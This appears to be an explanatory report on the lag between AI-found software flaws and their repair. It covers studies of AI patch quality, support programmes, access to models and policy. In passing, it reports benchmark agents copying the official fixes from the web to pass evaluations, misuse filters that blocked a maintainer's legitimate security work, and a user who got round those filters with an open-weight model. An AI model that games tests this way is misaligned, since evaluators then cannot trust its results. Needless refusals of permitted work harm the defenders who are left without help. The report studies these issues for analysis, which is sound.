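Someone who reports a flaw has to be right about only one mistake in one version of a program, while whoever repairs it has to change code that other people depend on. In the earlier image-library example, the patch must correct the faulty calculation, not just reject the picture that came with the report. Every valid picture must still open, and programs that call the library must still work. Reviewing the patch, adapting it to older releases, packaging it and installing it all take more time.

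Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough measure of the delay. Between 22 May, when Coopersmith recorded the early figures, and 2 November, reports to maintainers grew by about 21 a day and released fixes by only about three. The share of reports with a fix still doubled, from 6% to 12%. At three fixes a day, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, but many will never need a patch because they are mistaken or describe bugs that the maintainers have decided to leave.

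Maintainers had replied to most of these reports (3,635 of 5,087) by November, so at least 3,000 had received a reply but no known fix. Some of the replies may be rejections, but Anthropic does not publish how many.

Repair times vary widely. The maintainers of aiohttp merged eight fixes within hours, while PHP's team spent months in 2024 and 2025 unable to choose between patches that each broke something. GNOME has cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for bugs reported since 1 August, because most of its maintainers who fix a bug during the embargo do so in the first 30 days. If other projects follow the same pattern, most long delays involve reports that nobody has taken up, and a later deadline would do little to get those bugs fixed.

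Less is known about whether users install the fixes. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined known exploited flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as VPN gateways, and found that owners had fully repaired only about 54% of them over the year, with a median time of 32 days. Those figures predate the recent surge in patches, which gives administrators more updates to test. Pat Opet of JPMorganChase wants the industry to measure success by how many systems have the fix rather than how many fixes developers publish.

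### What AI-written patches achieve

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested patching at scale and awarded about three times as many points for a good patch as for an input that proved the flaw. The organisers ran each patch against the failing inputs from every team, so a system could not succeed by blocking only the input it had found. The finalists together repaired 43 of the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that most teams got more than 75% of their submitted patches right, but Theori got 31.7% right and Fuzzing Brain 23.3%. Both sometimes submitted patches for suspected flaws they could not trigger, but most of their errors came in bursts on a few challenges.

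*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, reports that 42 patches passed the team's own tests, but the organisers accepted only 31. The team never learned which patches had been rejected, because the organisers did not release their detailed assessments.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a much simpler approach, giving Claude Code a failing input and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws, with several attempts at each. It repaired 33 of them for $119.53 in model fees, or less than $4 per repaired flaw. Two experts then spent about a person-week checking whether the patches that passed automated tests were correct. This checking probably cost far more than the patches did, and cheaper models will not lower its cost.

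#### How a wrong patch passes its tests

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, show why such checks are necessary. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. An agent received a description of each bug and the faulty code, and its patch then went through four checks:

1. The program still had to build.
2. The input that had triggered the bug had to run ten times without causing the crash.
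3. The project's existing tests had to pass.
4. The patch had to pass tests that the project's own developers had added when they fixed the bug.

Developers write tests of the last kind to check that a fix addresses the cause and preserves the behaviour they intended. The table shows the share of the 112 bugs for which each model's patch passed.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed the developers' added tests |
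|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in nearly every case, which is the usual measure of success, but about a third of the patches that did so failed the developers' tests.

One of the bugs was in PHP's `range` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. PHP could crash when one endpoint was a number and the other was an empty list, because it treated both as text. An obvious patch is to check the endpoints just before that step and stop with an error unless both are text. This prevents the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it also rejects a number paired with a numeral written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Websites that rely on that pairing would break after a security update, the kind of damage PHP's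 developers feared when they hesitated over the out-of-memory flaw.

A secure patch can fail the developers' tests because it handles an edge case in a different but reasonable way, so the 60.7% may understate how many patches were acceptable. The figure may also be too low for today's strongest models, which are newer than Opus 4.7. On the other hand, all 112 bugs are historical, so a model may have seen some of the official fixes in training. In separate runs with looser settings, Le and colleagues saw agents find the official fix on the web or in the project's history and copy it. The main experiments blocked both routes, but scores from benchmarks that leave them open are probably too high.

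When the agent received instructions for building and testing the C and C++ projects, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%. The share that passed the developers' tests rose less, from 28% to 36%, or two more of the 25 cases.

Security flaws that do not cause a crash are harder still to repair. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) analyses 319 AI-written patches for flaws in Java programs. Of these, 24.8% removed the flaw and kept the program working. Another 10.3% passed every functional test but left the program open to attack, so a project's automated checks would have let them through. Such patches were most common for permission flaws, at 35%. Of the patches for programs that fail to check their input, 95% compiled but none fixed the flaw.

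The overall success rates in these tests are not comparable, because the flaws, languages and models differ. The error rates among patches that passed routine tests are more similar. About 26% of the winning team's patches in DARPA's final were wrong despite passing the team's own tests, as were 33% of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash and 29% of the Java patches that passed functional tests. A maintainer who merged every AI-written patch that passed such tests could expect a quarter to a third of them to leave the flaw in place or break something, at least with the models in these studies.

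Agents often go wrong by patching the code where the program crashed instead of the code that contains the mistake. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes Kumushi, a system that runs the program and ranks functions by the evidence that they caused the failure. In a test on 178 C and C++ flaws, human experts preferred its patches to those of OpenAI's Codex by a margin of 20%, a difference that automated checks did not detect. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar weakness in repairs to applications built on language models. Many patches blocked particular words in a model's output without restricting what the output could do. On average, 72.3% of patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests.

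#### Results inside companies

Companies report much better results on their own code. Chris Nims of Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he was discussing needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them all. He also argued that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it.

The 80% figure is consistent with the studies. Nims was describing fixes that reviewers left unchanged, and reviewers can miss the same errors that tests miss. The forum's notes omit the number of fixes and the kinds of flaw. A bank's repairs may include many routine ones, such as moving to a newer version of a library, which are easier than correcting a memory error in PHP. Capital One also releases software often and controls the systems that run it, so it can undo a bad fix quickly.

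OpenAI had Codex write all the patches in its internal security drive, which involved more than 250 people, and later withdrew 0.53% of the fixes. That rate is very low, but engineers usually withdraw a fix because it breaks something, so an incomplete repair that breaks nothing would stay in place. Follow-up checks also showed that some fixes had been merged into the code but not reached all the company's machines. If that happens at a company that runs its own servers, it must be far more common among users of an open-source library.

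Evidence from outside projects is thinner. In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that writes and checks security patches, and said the agent had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. People had reviewed every patch before submission. The count shows that such patches can meet maintainers' standards, but it excludes unsuccessful attempts, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* reports that human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes through OpenAI's Codex Security by June, a count that also excludes unsuccessful attempts.

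### What the support programmes give maintainers

Since someone has to review each patch, the value of a support programme depends largely on how much of that work it takes over.

| Programme | What projects receive | Who checks findings first | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet | Engineers, patches, tests and access to models | Trail of Bits | A first sprint, with more rounds planned |
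| Glasswing scans at Apache | Findings with draft patches | Apache's security team routes them and each project assesses its own | One round so far, with repeat scans planned |
| OSS Scanner | Reports, with patches when available | Nobody outside the project | Periodic scans until the project leaves |
| Akrites | A shared response team and help with fixes | The shared team | No end date given |
| Sovereign Tech Agency's grant for PHP | A security audit | Quarkslab, the auditor | One audit |

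Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's wider Daybreak programme for defenders, takes over the largest share of the repair work from maintainers. Trail of Bits confirms each flaw, corrects its severity and writes a patch in the form the project prefers. The firm argues that finding bugs is now the easy part and that its engineers are most useful in these later steps. OpenAI says projects also receive ChatGPT Pro, credits for its models and, in some cases, Codex Security. The programme is hard to scale because the first sprint covered 19 projects and took Trail of Bits' entire security research organisation, which a company can't commit indefinitely. Its engineers leave tests and scanning tools behind, so some of the benefit should last.

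#### Apache's scans

Anthropic gave the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of projects, $1.5 million and access to its models through Project Glasswing. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how its staff scanned 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August. Before the scans, the committees that run 75 of its projects wrote down which parts of their software matter most, what they trust by design and what they do not try to defend. Scans that used such a document cost about a fifth less, because the model did not have to rediscover decisions the project had already made.

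Each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch, and the reports listed the most urgent problems first, based on how people actually run the software. The foundation was pleased with the quality, but it has not published how many findings the projects accepted or how many of the patches they used. Its approach addresses the most common complaint about AI-written reports, which is that they don't follow a project's own rules about what counts as an attack.

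#### OSS Scanner and OpenSSL's view of it

Maintainers have to check the reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner themselves. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found the reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". About 18 months earlier, he had found AI reports "appalling". He most valued the working exploits, because they let an engineer verify a report at once.

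Professional testers gave a similar verdict on 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known, and one was wrong. The much weaker results for curl in November came from findings that the scanner had mostly rated low. A project should probably expect good reports about serious flaws and many more reports about minor ones.

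Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, because unchecked findings would only lengthen the queue at an overloaded project, but it means the scanner cannot help where the backlog is worst. Brand-new projects and most copies of existing ones do not normally qualify either. Unchecked findings carry no fixed 90-day deadline, which reduces the pressure on participants.

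#### Money, credits and staff

Most of the money for wider support comes from technology companies. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants, announced in March 2026, from seven donors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Open Source Security Foundation and Alpha-Omega, a fund for securing important open-source projects, manage the grants. Both are connected with the Linux Foundation. The grants are meant to help maintainers sort through the extra reports and fix the flaws. Alpha-Omega also gave Apache a tool for describing what its projects defend against.

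Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) adds $35 million in Claude credits for patching and automation in open-source software, starting with a few large pilot grants. The company's direct donations to open-source security groups through Glasswing came to $4 million. Credits can pay for drafting thousands of patches, but not for a maintainer to read them. If a maintainer's salary and overheads came to $150,000 a year, the $12.5 million in grants would employ about 83 people for one year, while Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects by November.

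PHP's experience suggests that paying staff to fix flaws matters more than paying to find them. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a publicly funded body that invests in open-source software, paid for PHP's 2024 audit, but work to fix the out-of-memory flaw then stalled, partly for lack of staff. The PHP Foundation says several people could not have worked on the fix full time in 2026 without its funding. It had hired one developer in July to handle security reports and another in September to make PHP harder to attack.

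A project's security work can depend heavily on one person. Michael Catanzaro, who handled GNOME's security reports for six years, planned to step down in November and was looking for a successor. GNOME's security team has also stopped forwarding reports to projects that ban AI-generated content, because most reports now contain some. Those projects may receive fewer poor reports, but they will also miss real flaws.

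Akrites is the most ambitious attempt to share the work. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June with backing from companies including Amazon, Google and JPMorganChase, and initial funding from Alpha-Omega. Its shared team is supposed to send maintainers one confirmed report and a tested fix, instead of several conflicting versions from different companies. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will write and release fixes itself. It will not do this for maintainers who are active but overwhelmed, which is the more common case.

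The arrangement relies on its members keeping flaws secret until a fix is ready, yet one of its founders, Chainguard, released the PHP fix ahead of schedule in October. Even so, a single response team would reduce duplicate reports and could give volunteers a steady group to work with. Stig Palmquist, who represents Perl archives, argued at the CVE Program's forum that the industry should reward people for fixing flaws as well as for finding them, since a report by itself only passes the researcher's work to someone else.

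### The dispute over access to models

Anthropic and OpenAI both give selected defenders capabilities they withhold from the public. They argue that the same skills serve attack and defence, so a head start gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can find them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but blocked its use for security work that could also help attackers. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders whose identity and purpose it has verified.

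By August, Anthropic had begun to distinguish between using a model directly and receiving only its results. Security companies can build Mythos 5 into their products, so that a customer receives a list of patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Business customers can also scan their own code with it through a service called Claude Security, which requires a person to approve each patch. These limits should prevent the most obvious misuse, but they are less effective for open-source software, because anyone can copy the code and present it as their own project. An attacker can also use a detailed finding to locate a flaw, and a weaker model may then be able to write the exploit.

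Filters hinder casual attackers, as OpenAI's did in the exploit tests by Wang and colleagues, but they also hinder defenders. Claude's filters blocked Anil Madhavapeddy from searching his own OCaml library for flaws, though he was the person best placed to fix them, so he turned to an open-weight model. An attacker could have used the same model without being blocked.

Verification favours organisations with the staff to apply for it and the budget to pay for it. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE Program's forum that access to the strongest security models takes money and infrastructure that many organisations and researchers lack. Claude Security requires an enterprise plan and charges for use. Both companies have widened access since the spring, and free programmes reach some important open-source projects. But a hospital with one administrator, or a little-known software library with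 one volunteer, is still likely to get access last.

#### Open-weight models and the length of the head start

Restrictions on American models do not bind developers elsewhere, and in the AI Security Institute's comparison, DeepSeek's open-weight model was only about five months behind. Users can remove any filter added to an open model after training, so developers can try to limit misuse through the training itself. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous version's 33%.

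The removal therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, while its other improvements left it 48 points ahead of its predecessor. Much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can also train it on the missing material. Removing that material was still a useful precaution, but it slows attackers only slightly.

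If open models trail by about five months, many repairs take too long to benefit from the head start. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known fix more than five months later. Restricted access protects a company like Google, which can patch Chrome and send users the update within days. It does much less for volunteer projects, unless the companies that restrict their models also help pay for repairs.

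In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause temporarily denies attackers the newest Claude models and gives the company a reason to fix filters that also block legitimate work. Meanwhile, defenders without special access have to use older Claude models or competitors' models, including open-weight ones. The benefit depends on how soon other developers release similarly capable models.

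OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* accepts vetted access but urges governments to speed it up, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. It also urges them to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities capable AI and practical help. OpenAI sells such models and would gain from public spending on them, but its point about practical help is sound, because a small utility that receives a list of flaws still needs someone to install the fixes.

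### What governments have done

Governments have been more willing to set patching deadlines than to fund repairs. CISA gives federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous exploited flaws, which speeds up installation but does not add people to write the patches. The deadline does not apply to private companies.

Some public money has gone into repair. DARPA and ARPA-H funded the AI Cyber Challenge and arranged for the finalists' code to become open source, so smaller organisations can build on systems that would otherwise have remained private. The Sovereign Tech Agency has directly funded work on open-source software, including the PHP audit. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to extend Mythos access to organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

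The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may eventually do the most to change who repairs flaws. Some companies now wait for volunteers to repair shared libraries, but from December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must report it to the component's maintainer and fix it in the product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code. Maintainers will still have to review what they receive, and some companies may send careless AI-written patches to meet the requirement.
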